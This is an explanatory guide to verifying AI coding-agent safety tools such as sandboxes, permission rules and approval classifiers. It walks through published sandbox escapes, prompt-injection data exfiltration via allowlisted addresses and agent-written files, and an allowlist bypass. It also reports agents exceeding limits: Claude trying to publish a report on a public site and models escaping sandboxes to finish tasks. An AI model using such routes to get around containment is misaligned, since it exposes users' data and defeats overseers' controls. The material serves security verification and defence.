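# How to verify the safety tools that AI developers ship

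## What safety tools for AI agents do

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or using the web. An agent can delete a folder or send data to a stranger, so developers ship agents with safety tools, which are features meant to limit the harm an agent can do. Three kinds are common. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. A permission system applies rules to allow an action, deny it, or prompt the user for approval. An approval classifier is a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action, so that a person doesn't have to approve it.

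Most of the public evidence about these tools concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers run these agents on their own computers, which also hold their passwords and their employers' code, and usually have only the developer's claim that the safety tools work.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer opens a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history, and types "run the tests in this repository". The text first goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that carries out or blocks the model's actions. OpenAI describes Codex's harness as a loop that prepares the model's instructions, adds the user's text, performs any tool call the model returns, and feeds the result into the next round.

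The model does not run anything itself. It outputs a structured request, and other code performs the operation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. For a JavaScript project, the request might name the shell, the tool for running typed commands, and give the command `npm test`. At this point the command has not run. If the model requested something dangerous, the harness would have to stop it. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) makes this point about all such agents.

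The harness next checks the permission rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific, so a user who denies every command beginning with `aws` cannot use a narrower allow rule to make an exception. Docker's *Permissions* describes another agent tool that checks allow rules before ask rules, so an allow rule for `npm test` would take precedence over a matching ask rule, the reverse of Claude Code. For programs built on Claude Code's harness, Anthropic lists six steps: the user's own checking scripts (hooks), deny rules, ask rules, the session's general permission mode, allow rules, and finally a call to the application, which can ask a person to decide.

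If no rule settles the matter and the session is in manual mode, the programmer sees the command and chooses whether to run it. Choosing "yes, and don't ask again" saves an allow rule for later test runs. People who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them. This approval fatigue is the main reason developers have looked for replacements for the prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

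Permission rules are also weak because they match only the text of a command. A rule that allows `npm test` lets the project's own test script run, and that script can open files and start other programs. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, an agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands and whatever they start. A control on the file tools does not automatically cover the shell commands. Anthropic confirms this for its deny rules. A rule against reading a secrets file stops the file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognises, but it does not stop a script that opens the file itself.

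In auto mode, the approval classifier decides in place of the programmer whether to allow an action. Auto mode is now the default for Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies permission rules first, then automatically allows read-only actions and edits inside the working folder, with some exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the programmer has saved a narrow allow rule for `npm test`, the tests run without going through the classifier, because auto mode suspends only allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. When a command goes to the classifier, Claude Code sends it with the user's messages but removes the results of earlier tool calls, so that hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try another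 way.

Codex's optional reviewer agent checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox, and everything inside the sandbox proceeds without review, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains.

Once the harness allows the command, the tests run as a process on the computer, and only the operating system can still restrict them. When Claude Code's sandbox is on, the test process and anything it starts can write only to the working folder and a temporary folder, regardless of which rule allowed the command. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer, including files of stored passwords, but the user can block access to those files.

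The tests may also try to download something. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command cannot reach the network directly, and its traffic must pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an allowlist of permitted addresses. Claude Code's list starts empty, and when a command tries to reach a new address, Claude Code either asks the user or has the classifier review it. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic and relies on the address the program supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list.

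When the tests finish, their output goes back to the model, which decides what to do next. It may edit a file, which Claude Code handles differently from the test run because its sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead, and add-on programs that connect the agent to other services run with the user's full access.

### Kinds of isolation

The forms of isolation differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer on which the agent runs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, matters most. Every program must make system calls to the kernel to open a file or a network connection. If the isolated program and the host share a kernel, a fault in that kernel can let the program escape its isolation.

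Operating-system sandboxes are the lightest form of isolation. macOS has one built in, called Seatbelt. On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with a restricted view of the files and the network. Codex adds seccomp, a filter on system calls. The restricted command still runs as an ordinary process on the host and shares the host's kernel, its installed software and any real files the sandbox lets it reach. Anthropic accepts this for many single developers and recommends gVisor or a virtual machine to anyone who needs kernel-level separation.

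A container uses a Linux feature called namespaces to give a program its own view of the file system, running processes and network. The program still shares the host's kernel and any host folders that the user mounts (makes visible inside the container). Users commonly run the whole agent in the container, including its harness, so that the file tools and add-ons are under the same limits as the shell commands.

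gVisor adds a layer between a container and the kernel. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them in a program of its own, without involving the real kernel. Malicious code would first have to defeat that program, and would then have only limited access to the kernel beneath. The host's kernel is still shared, through a much narrower opening, and the extra layer costs some speed. Anthropic runs the code that its chat product writes in gVisor containers on its own servers.

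A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel. It shares the host's physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides that hardware among virtual machines. A fault in the virtual machine's kernel does not directly expose the host, but a fault in the hypervisor, or in the code that imitates disks and network cards, might. Anthropic therefore cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine because few of its users can judge whether a shell command is safe.

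A sandbox's protection also depends on who can lift its limits. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we contain Claude across products* that persuasive malicious text or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no such outside process. Isolation also doesn't protect what the user places inside it. Anthropic notes that an agent that can write to a project can damage it, and that an agent with any route to the network can leak whatever it can read.

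### Three kinds of danger

Whether a tool is good enough depends on the threat model, a description of who or what the tool is meant to stop, what abilities they have, and which threats are out of scope. Anthropic sorts the dangers by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

Users make mistakes, and a few intend harm. A user may tell the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it, or to skip a check because it is annoying. A prompt that shows the full command helps only if the user can understand it.

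An agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. When an upload to an internal drive once failed at Anthropic, the company's model, Claude, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the approval classifier blocked it. Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task. According to Anthropic, better models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so the danger does not simply shrink as models improve.

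Outside attackers mostly work through what the agent reads. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. A repository's README file is a typical place for these instructions, and in the example above, a line in the test output would also work. Attackers can also target the harness or the proxy directly, as they would any other software.

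The kinds of safety tools overlap in practice. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude Code sent the passwords in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the passwords from being sent.

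### The problem of misplaced reliance

Developers offer these tools partly so that people can supervise agents less. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox as a way to let Claude run more autonomously with fewer prompts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same case for Codex, saying that users can more easily let the agent work independently when they can trust enforced limits and not only the agent's intentions. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most shell commands run without asking the user because the sandbox is meant to contain them.

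Turning off approval prompts because the agent runs in a sandbox is sensible as long as the sandbox works. If the sandbox has a hole, a programmer who trusts it enough to turn off the prompts and leave the agent running overnight is in more danger than one who has no sandbox but reads each command before approving it and keeps important passwords on another machine.

It is unclear how many users resemble the second programmer. Permission prompts offer little protection to people who approve them almost by reflex, and according to a 2026 count by Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. A leaky sandbox mainly harms people who gave up precautions that worked, since those who would have bypassed the checks anyway lose little.

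Users are unlikely to notice when a sandbox fails to protect them. If it blocks too little, the tests still pass, whereas blocking too much makes them fail and leads the user to look for the cause. If a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although a setting can make the program exit instead. Codex shows a warning at startup when the Linux component is missing. Even after a theft, the records may look normal, because the log of an agent that followed an injected instruction can show only a successful, authorised request.

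### Verifying a tool and judging a model

Verifying a safety tool means finding out whether it does what its developer claims, which is separate from judging the model. A study of the model might measure how often an agent tries to read a password file, while a check of the sandbox tests whether the attempt succeeds. The sandbox check does not need a model, because any small program can make the attempt. The two are easy to confuse in daily use, because a well-behaved agent may work for months inside a broken sandbox without trying anything the sandbox should block.

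A tool can also do what it claims and still fail the user. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's own address, so that address had to be on the allowlist, and the proxy correctly let the upload through. The tool restricted where Cowork could send data, as claimed, but didn't stop the data from reaching someone else's account at an allowed address. Anthropic then added a check that rejects requests carrying credentials other than the user's.

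Approval classifiers are safety tools that are themselves models, so they fall between the two kinds of inquiry. A classifier will sometimes be wrong, so no single test can show that it works. A developer can instead claim a false negative rate, which is the share of actions the classifier lets through out of all those it should block. An outsider can check this rate only by measuring it over many actions.

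For sandboxes and permission systems, the most important limit is the security boundary, which the developer promises to enforce. Any crossing of it counts as a fault to be fixed. Such a fault can receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities that organisations use to learn what to patch. A weakness that the promise does not cover may get neither a CVE nor a fix. For instance, Anthropic states that a deny rule for a shell command is not a security boundary, because the same program can run in a form the rule does not match. Few limits are labelled this clearly. Plaskett, who examined Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor in May 2026, found it hard to tell which attacks the developers would treat as faults and which they would consider intended behaviour.

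## Stating the claim that is to be verified

Plaskett's difficulty in telling faults from intended behaviour starts with how developers describe their tools. Nobody can check the statement "the agent is sandboxed" as it stands. If an agent contacts an outside server, the developer can answer that the user had an old version, had never turned the sandbox on, or had approved that address, or that the connection came from a tool the sandbox doesn't cover. Each answer may be fair, but if the developer has one for every possible result, the user can't rely on the statement.

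A claim that someone can check has six parts:

- Version: the release of the software that the claim covers.
- Platform: the operating system, and whether the agent runs on the user's computer or on the developer's servers.
- Configuration: the settings that have to be on or off.
- Threat model: who or what the tool is meant to stop, and what they are able to do.
- Property: the thing that cannot happen, worded so that a single observation could refute it.
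- Exclusions: what the claim leaves out.

Version and platform matter because products change quickly. According to an earlier copy of Anthropic's help page on Claude Cowork, only the agent's code ran in a virtual machine on the user's device, while file edits in connected folders and web fetches ran directly on the device. According to the current page, Anthropic runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default and keeps local execution for existing desktop deployments. A new user therefore learns very little from a test of the local virtual machine.

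The exclusions need to be public before anyone runs a test. If a developer announces an exclusion only after someone reports a fault, outsiders can't tell whether it was part of the design.

### A worked example

Anthropic writes that "network is denied by default" in Claude Code's sandbox. A tester first has to settle what "default" means, because the sandbox itself is off until the user turns it on. The claim applies to a sandbox that is already running.

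Even then, what "denied" means depends on the permission mode. For an unlisted address, Claude Code may only ask the user or have the classifier review the connection, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks, it allows the connection. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code refuses unlisted addresses in every mode only if the user turns on the strict allowlist setting or an administrator sets a similar lock.

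Users may also expand the allowlist without expecting to, because saving a rule that lets the built-in web tool fetch pages from a site also lets sandboxed commands reach that site. Some commands can also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may retry the command outside, without a prompt if a saved allow rule matches the command. Users can also exempt commands from the sandbox by name.

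Recent releases have changed several of these behaviours. Before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings file could turn the retries back on after the user had turned them off. It could also send the sandbox's traffic to a different proxy, where Claude Code's own network rules don't apply.

Enforcement differs by platform. On Linux, Claude Code runs the command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside. On macOS, it relies on Seatbelt to block all network access except to the proxy. Native Windows has no sandbox. Linux also has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without this filter, a sandboxed command might connect to the outside through a local service.

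The property has to concern connections and not data, because the output of every command goes back to the model on Anthropic's servers anyway. With these points settled, the sentence becomes:

> In Claude Code 2.1.285 on Linux, no shell command that the agent runs, and no process that such a command starts, can open a network connection to another computer if the sandbox is required at startup, the socket filter is installed, the strict allowlist is on and empty, the built-in proxy is in use, and retries and exemptions are off. This holds even if an attacker wrote the command, as long as the attacker controls nothing outside the sandbox and cannot break the Linux kernel. The claim does not cover the built-in web tools, hooks, add-on programs or commands that the user types.

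To test the claim, a tester sets up a server, writes a small program that tries to reach it in every way the tester can think of, and has the agent run the program inside the sandbox. The tester also runs the program outside the sandbox to check that the server can answer. A single connection from inside the sandbox refutes the claim. If none arrives, the tester has shown only that those attempts failed.

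The exact claim is much narrower than the original sentence, and a user can see from it what to worry about. For example, someone who has installed five add-on programs learns that the sandbox doesn't keep those programs off the network.

OpenAI says something similar about Codex, that "the agent runs with network access turned off" by default, but the facts behind its statement differ from those behind Anthropic's. Codex's sandbox is on from the start. Its web search tool is also on, but by default it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, a setup phase has network access before the agent begins work. So a Codex agent with "network access turned off" can still read text that strangers wrote on the web, and OpenAI tells users to treat that text as untrusted.

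### Defaults and coverage in three coding agents

Plaskett's comparison of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, published by the security consultancy NCC Group, covers the desktop and terminal versions, which people run on their own computers. It leaves out cloud agents, direct use of the developers' programming interfaces, plugins and most other add-ons. It focuses more on attacks that run code than on attacks that steal data.

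The defaults differed a good deal. Claude Code's terminal version left its sandbox off and relied on permission rules. Cursor's desktop editor on macOS had its sandbox on and let the agent write files and run commands in the project folder without asking. Claude Code usually asked the user before contacting any outside address. Cursor asked only about addresses that weren't on its built-in list of trusted ones. Some of the trusted addresses, such as GitHub, host material that anyone can upload, so an attacker could use them to deliver instructions and collect data.

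The products also handled unfamiliar folders differently. Before doing anything else, the terminal versions of Claude Code and Cursor prompted users to say whether they trusted the folder. Cursor's desktop editor did not show this prompt by default.

Some of the agents' tools ran without a sandbox. The sandbox typically covered shell commands, and whether it covered anything else depended on the product, the platform and the settings. For example, Claude Code's dynamic workflows let the model write and run JavaScript. In May 2026 these scripts ran outside any operating-system sandbox, which left the approval prompt as the only barrier. The prompt showed the full script only if the user clicked to see it, so Plaskett thought someone could trick a user into approving commands without understanding them.

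With so much variation, Plaskett inferred the boundaries partly from the faults that developers had already agreed to fix. In folders the user had already trusted, most of these faults were escapes from the sandbox, actions that skipped a required prompt, or changes to the agent's own settings files. This is a sensible method when developers don't publish their boundaries, but it can find a boundary only after someone has crossed it and the developer has responded.

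### What users and developers each have to protect

Roughly, Plaskett holds users responsible for securing the computer and the environment in which the agent runs, and developers responsible for protecting files outside the project folder and for making the sandbox and network controls work. Plaskett adds that nobody should count the model's refusals as a boundary, since an attacker can make a harmful action look like routine work.

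Responsibility passes to the user when they accept the trust prompt. If a repository's code runs before the user has agreed to trust the folder, the developer is at fault. If the user agrees and the repository's settings then launch a script, developers regard this as a risk the user accepted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings during startup and ran a hook defined there before it displayed the prompt. Anthropic fixed all three faults by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

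That rule is clear but demands a lot of users. A programmer who clones a repository to read it has to decide whether to trust it before reading it, and Plaskett concedes that people who don't review every settings file remain at risk. The division also doesn't settle who is responsible when the agent writes a file inside the project folder, where it is allowed to write, and another program then runs that file with the user's full access.

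### Files that other programs trust

Most of the sandbox escapes that the company Pillar Security published in July 2026 fall into or near this gap. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

Three of the findings concerned Cursor alone. In each, the agent changed files inside the project, and a part of the editor that ran outside the sandbox later acted on them as trusted code or configuration. One of the two Antigravity findings was of the same kind. Another finding affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, where a background service with wide powers over the computer carried out requests from the sandboxed agent. The remaining two were more ordinary. Codex treated certain commands as safe based on their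 names and overlooked options that let them do more. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed every operation except those on a list of forbidden ones, and the list had gaps.

Cursor and OpenAI treated the findings as faults. Cursor fixed its three, and OpenAI fixed the Codex command list and paid a bounty for a high-severity fault. Cohen and colleagues list the shared finding as fixed too. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but downgraded them because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository that contained hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google patched neither. Pillar replied, according to the same article, that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents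 bring.

Google's view has some merit. The attack needs a user who trusts the wrong repository and a model that follows the injected instructions, and Plaskett found that models vary enough in whether they follow them to make such attacks unreliable. Pillar also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells software that monitors what happens to files after an agent writes them. But Google's argument works only if hostile repositories are unusual. If the threat model already includes prompt injection through a repository, as it does for most coding agents, the test starts from the condition that Google calls difficult. The boundary has still failed, though the difficulty of the attack may lower the priority of a repair.

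Whether these cases count as failures depends on which property is being verified. In the cases where another program ran the agent's files, "A sandboxed command cannot write outside the project folder" remained true, but "A sandboxed command cannot cause code to run outside the sandbox" was false. Users probably assume the second property, but no developer could promise it without limits, because people use coding agents to write programs they will later run. A more realistic property would be that no program outside the sandbox runs anything the agent wrote unless the user deliberately starts it.

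Anthropic partly does this. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a list of sensitive files within the project, including editor settings and the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. The list helps, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which files other programs will act on. Cohen and colleagues raise much the same objection to sandboxes that allow everything except what is explicitly forbidden.

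### Data sent to an approved address

The fault described earlier, which let Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic's own approved address, was older than Cowork. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recounts that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the same fault in the code-running feature of Claude's chat product on 25 October 2025. The default network setting there was labelled "Package managers only", which suggests that the agent can do little more than install software, but Anthropic's address was the first entry on its list of approved addresses.

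Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Its documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Rehberger objected that this was a security fault in the default network settings. The problem went beyond the model being fooled, because the sandbox could have restricted Claude to the logged-in user's account. On 30 October Anthropic agreed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error.

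The fault was still there when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it in Cowork, where the upload needed no human approval. Anthropic had called Cowork a research preview with unique risks, and told users to keep sensitive files away from it and watch for signs of prompt injection. PromptArmor, a company that assesses AI products, thought it unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers, especially as Anthropic was encouraging them to let Cowork organise their desktops. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic then acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine.

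A general warning about data theft was public from the beginning, and Anthropic is right that the proxy did what its designers intended. But the warning was too broad to be a useful exclusion. It amounted to a notice that data might leak somehow, in a product whose network controls existed largely to prevent leaks. A user could not have worked out from it that an approved address led to other people's accounts.

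Anthropic now regards approving an address as permitting everything a program can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. The repair changed the property to test from "traffic goes only to approved addresses" to "requests to Anthropic's address use only the user's own session". Any allowlist that includes a site where strangers hold accounts, as Cursor's default list did, needs a similar second condition.

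### Attacks that begin on the host

The security company Armadin reported another Cowork fault to Anthropic on 20 March 2026. Four days later Anthropic answered that the fault did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker would already need to be running code on the host. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes the fault, which Armadin confirmed on version 1.9255.2.0 of the Claude desktop program for Windows.

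The fault was in a background service that passes commands from the desktop program into Cowork's virtual machine. Armadin's code impersonated that program, and the service forwarded its requests without checking them properly. This gave Armadin full control inside the virtual machine, including the ability to switch off its network restrictions. The "escape" in the headline was from an inner sandbox into the rest of the virtual machine, not from the virtual machine to the host, where Armadin's code had been running from the start.

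The best argument for Anthropic's answer is that Cowork's virtual machine exists to protect the computer from the agent, and an attacker who already runs code on the computer can generally read the user's files without Cowork. Armadin had a different concern. It argued that a virtual machine on an office worker's computer gives an intruder somewhere to hide, because it is hard for security software to monitor. Anthropic concedes the factual part of this argument, acknowledging in its own account of Cowork that the isolation keeps out a company's monitoring software and that the logs it offers instead are no substitute for live monitoring.

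Both positions can be correct, because the sandbox did not fail to contain the agent, but installing Cowork did give an intruder something new to use. If Anthropic's published threat model had explicitly excluded programs already running on the host, Armadin could have presented its work as a criticism of the threat model, and there would have been less to dispute. The public record doesn't make the scope any clearer, since Rapid7, a security company, lists a CVE for an earlier Cowork fault on macOS that also required the attacker to be running code on the host.

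The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes a later attack that began inside Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac and ended with the agent reading and writing files across the whole computer. Researchers at the company Accomplish AI disclosed the attack on 23 July 2026. A fault in the virtual machine's Linux kernel gave the agent administrator rights there, which let it reach far more of the Mac than the folder the user had connected. Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, although the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. The reason Anthropic gave Armadin cannot apply here, because the attacker needed no code on the host.

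Suppose Anthropic had published this claim for the local version of Cowork: code inside the virtual machine, even with administrator rights there, cannot read host files outside the folders the user has connected. Armadin's work would have been outside the claim's scope, while Accomplish AI's work would have refuted the claim.

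## What open source code lets outsiders check

An outsider can check a precise claim, such as the one about Claude Code's network access, by attacking the running sandbox or by reading the code that enforces the limit. The code contains the rule applied to every connection attempt, so a careful reader may find a gap that tests missed.

Reading depends on the developer publishing the code. Open source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone read, change and reuse it. People often treat "it's open source" as an answer to whether a tool is safe, but the phrase can mean four separate things:

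- Anyone can read the code.
- Someone competent has read it, looking for the kind of fault in question.
- An outsider can rebuild the program from the public code and get exactly what the developer ships.
- When someone finds a fault, the repair reaches the people who run the tool, and they learn that they needed it.

Publishing the code establishes only that people can read it. The rest takes work, much of it by people whom the developer doesn't employ.

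### From source code to shipped program

Most users install a finished file that the developer made from the source code. Developers usually make this file with a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Anyone who controls the compiler, the build scripts or the machine that runs them can change the program during the build. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler could add a back door (a hidden way in) to a program whose source code was clean.

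Signing protects a later stage, after the program has been built. The developer uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a signature from the finished file. The user's computer checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed since signing. A valid signature therefore shows that whoever holds the key approved the file, but not which source code went into it. If an intruder alters the program before the developer signs it, the signature is still valid.

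Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, reported that they had gained control of the pipeline that publishes the official package of the coding agent Codex on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. An attacker with that control could have given users an altered package without changing the public code.

Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether a shipped program came from its published source code. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, tools and instructions gets a file bit-for-bit identical to the developer's. To check a release, an outsider downloads the exact source revision, installs the listed versions of the tools, builds the program on a separate machine and compares the result with the shipped file. If the two match, the shipped program came from that source, unless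 the outsider's tools carry the same hidden change as the developer's. If several unconnected people get the same file, an intruder would have had to corrupt all their machines to hide a change.

Builds of the same code usually differ for mundane reasons. Compilers record the date, folder names, or the order in which the disk listed the files, and any of these makes two untampered builds differ. Outsiders also have to remove any signature embedded in the program before comparing builds, because only the developer can produce it. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though a match is strong evidence against it. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a Linux operating system, has worked on making its builds reproducible since 2013 and can now reproduce most of its packages.

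A provenance statement is a weaker alternative to a reproducible build. The service that built a file signs a record of the source revision and build script it used. npm supports these statements, and they take developers much less effort than reproducible builds. However, the user has to trust the build service, and the record can be accurate even if an intruder tampered with something else the build used.

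### How much of Codex and Claude Code is open

According to OpenAI's *Open source*, the company publishes the code of Codex's terminal program and software development kit, but not the code of its extension for code editors or its web version. Someone who runs Codex in a terminal can therefore read the code of its harness. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness uses the sandbox and how the sandbox works on macOS, Linux and Windows, so a reader can compare the description with the code. A customer who uses Codex on OpenAI's servers can check less, because only the base environment there is open.

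Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026) found that in February 2026 the public repository for Anthropic's Claude Code held documentation, examples and plugins, but none of the program's own source code. Anthropic shipped the program in compiled form under a commercial licence. Agent Safehouse therefore had to infer how the program behaved from its documentation and release notes, and marked its findings as inferences.

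Anthropic released the code behind Claude Code's sandbox, a package called sandbox-runtime, as an open source research preview in October 2025, and still builds the sandbox on it. Outsiders can read how the package turns an allowlist into limits on a command. They can't read the closed code around it, which decides whether a command enters the sandbox at all, applies the permission rules and shows the trust prompt. The three faults that let a repository's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder were all in Claude Code's startup process, outside the open package, so a reader could have checked every line of sandbox-runtime without finding them.

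Outsiders could briefly read the rest too, after Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) traced the leak to a debugging file in version 2.1.88 that exposed about 512,000 lines. Copies spread within hours, and thousands of developers analysed them. But a leak is a poor basis for verification, because it covers one version of a program that changes constantly, and outsiders can't tell how much of what they read still holds in later releases.

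### The argument for openness

The case for publishing a security design is older than software. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. The programmer Eric Raymond added a claim about readers in the 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Applied to a safety tool, the two ideas make an argument with four premises:

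1. Attackers will learn how the tool works whether or not the developer publishes the code.
2. If the developer publishes it, people able to spot faults will read it.
3. Those people will mostly report the faults they find and not exploit them.
4. The developer will repair the faults, and the repairs will reach users.

If all four hold, people who use a published tool face fewer lasting faults than people who use a secret one.

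Attackers can learn a great deal about any tool that runs on users' computers by installing it, taking the compiled program apart and trying attacks until one works. After the leak, they could also read most of Claude Code. Secrecy therefore gives a sandbox very little protection. But Kerckhoffs's principle is only that a good design doesn't need secrecy. Publishing a bad design doesn't fix it, and makes its faults easier for attackers to find.

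The principle also fits sandboxes better than approval classifiers. A cipher's owner can change the key after a theft, but a classifier has no key to change. It makes mistakes that nobody has fully mapped, and an attacker with a private copy could practise against it without limit. Publishing a classifier's model therefore carries a risk that publishing a sandbox's code mostly doesn't.

It is much less certain that people read the code. The standard counterexample is Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, the open source library that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The code did not check a length supplied by the other computer, so a stranger could make a server send back pieces of its memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012. A researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the fault independently, and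 it became public in April 2014.

A simple mistake survived for two years in OpenSSL, some of the most widely used open code in the world. The library had only one full-time developer, and most of the companies that depended on it seem to have assumed that somebody else was checking it. Many people could read the code, but that was almost no indication of how many did. Outsiders did eventually find the fault, which counts in favour of openness, and anyone could then confirm the cause and inspect the repair.

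People who work on open source code can be dishonest, as the back door in xz, a widely used compression library, showed. Someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions for more than two years and became one of xz's maintainers, the people who approve changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a back door that could let its owner into some Linux servers. In March Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and reported the back door before the bad version had reached most stable Linux systems.

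The program's behaviour prompted Freund to start searching, and the open code let him trace the cause. Reading the public repository would have been of limited help, because part of the malicious code was only in the archive that Linux distributors downloaded to build the library, and the rest looked like test data. A reproducible build would not have caught the back door, since anyone who rebuilt xz from that archive would have got the same one. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the difference.

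The remaining objection to publishing code is that attackers can read it too. Their best opportunity often comes after a fault is fixed, because anyone can compare the old and new versions to find where it was. Publication then helps users only if they receive the fix before attackers exploit the fault.

### Two faults in Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Claude Code's sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, and the open package behind it contained two network faults from the start.

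The first bug affected users who had chosen the strictest setting, an empty allowlist, which meant no network access according to the package's documentation. The code turned on the filtering proxy only if the list had entries, which was reasonable, but it used the same check to control whether the network was restricted at all. With an empty list, sandboxed commands could therefore reach any server on the internet. A list with a single entry worked as documented.

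A GitHub user called bendrucker raised the problem in the public repository on 18 November. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, found it independently by reading the code, confirmed it in Claude Code and reported it to Anthropic on 21 November. Anthropic fixed the package three days later and shipped the fix in Claude Code on 26 November, ending a fault that had lasted 37 days. The public advisory, which appears in GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, thanks bendrucker, which probably explains why SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* credits a researcher other than Guan.

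In December the fault received a catalogue entry, CVE-2025-66479, which covered only sandbox-runtime. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan also asked for an entry for Claude Code, and that Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library". Claude Code's release notes described the update as a fix to how the proxy looked up addresses and did not mention security.

Anthropic's reason has some basis in ordinary practice. A CVE often names the component that contains the fault, and organisations look for that component in the products they run. But the search is harder when the component is inside a closed, compiled program, and Guan told SecurityWeek that most Claude Code users don't know the library exists. Someone who had set an empty allowlist in October to protect company passwords had no practical way to learn that the network had been open for five weeks.

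The second fault lasted longer and affected allowlists with a wildcard, an entry that permits every address ending in a given name. The filter checked the whole text of a requested address, but the operating system stopped reading partway through, so the filter could approve an address that looked permitted while the operating system connected to a different one. Filters are known to be vulnerable when another program interprets the same input differently, and formal verification can sometimes rule out such mismatches.

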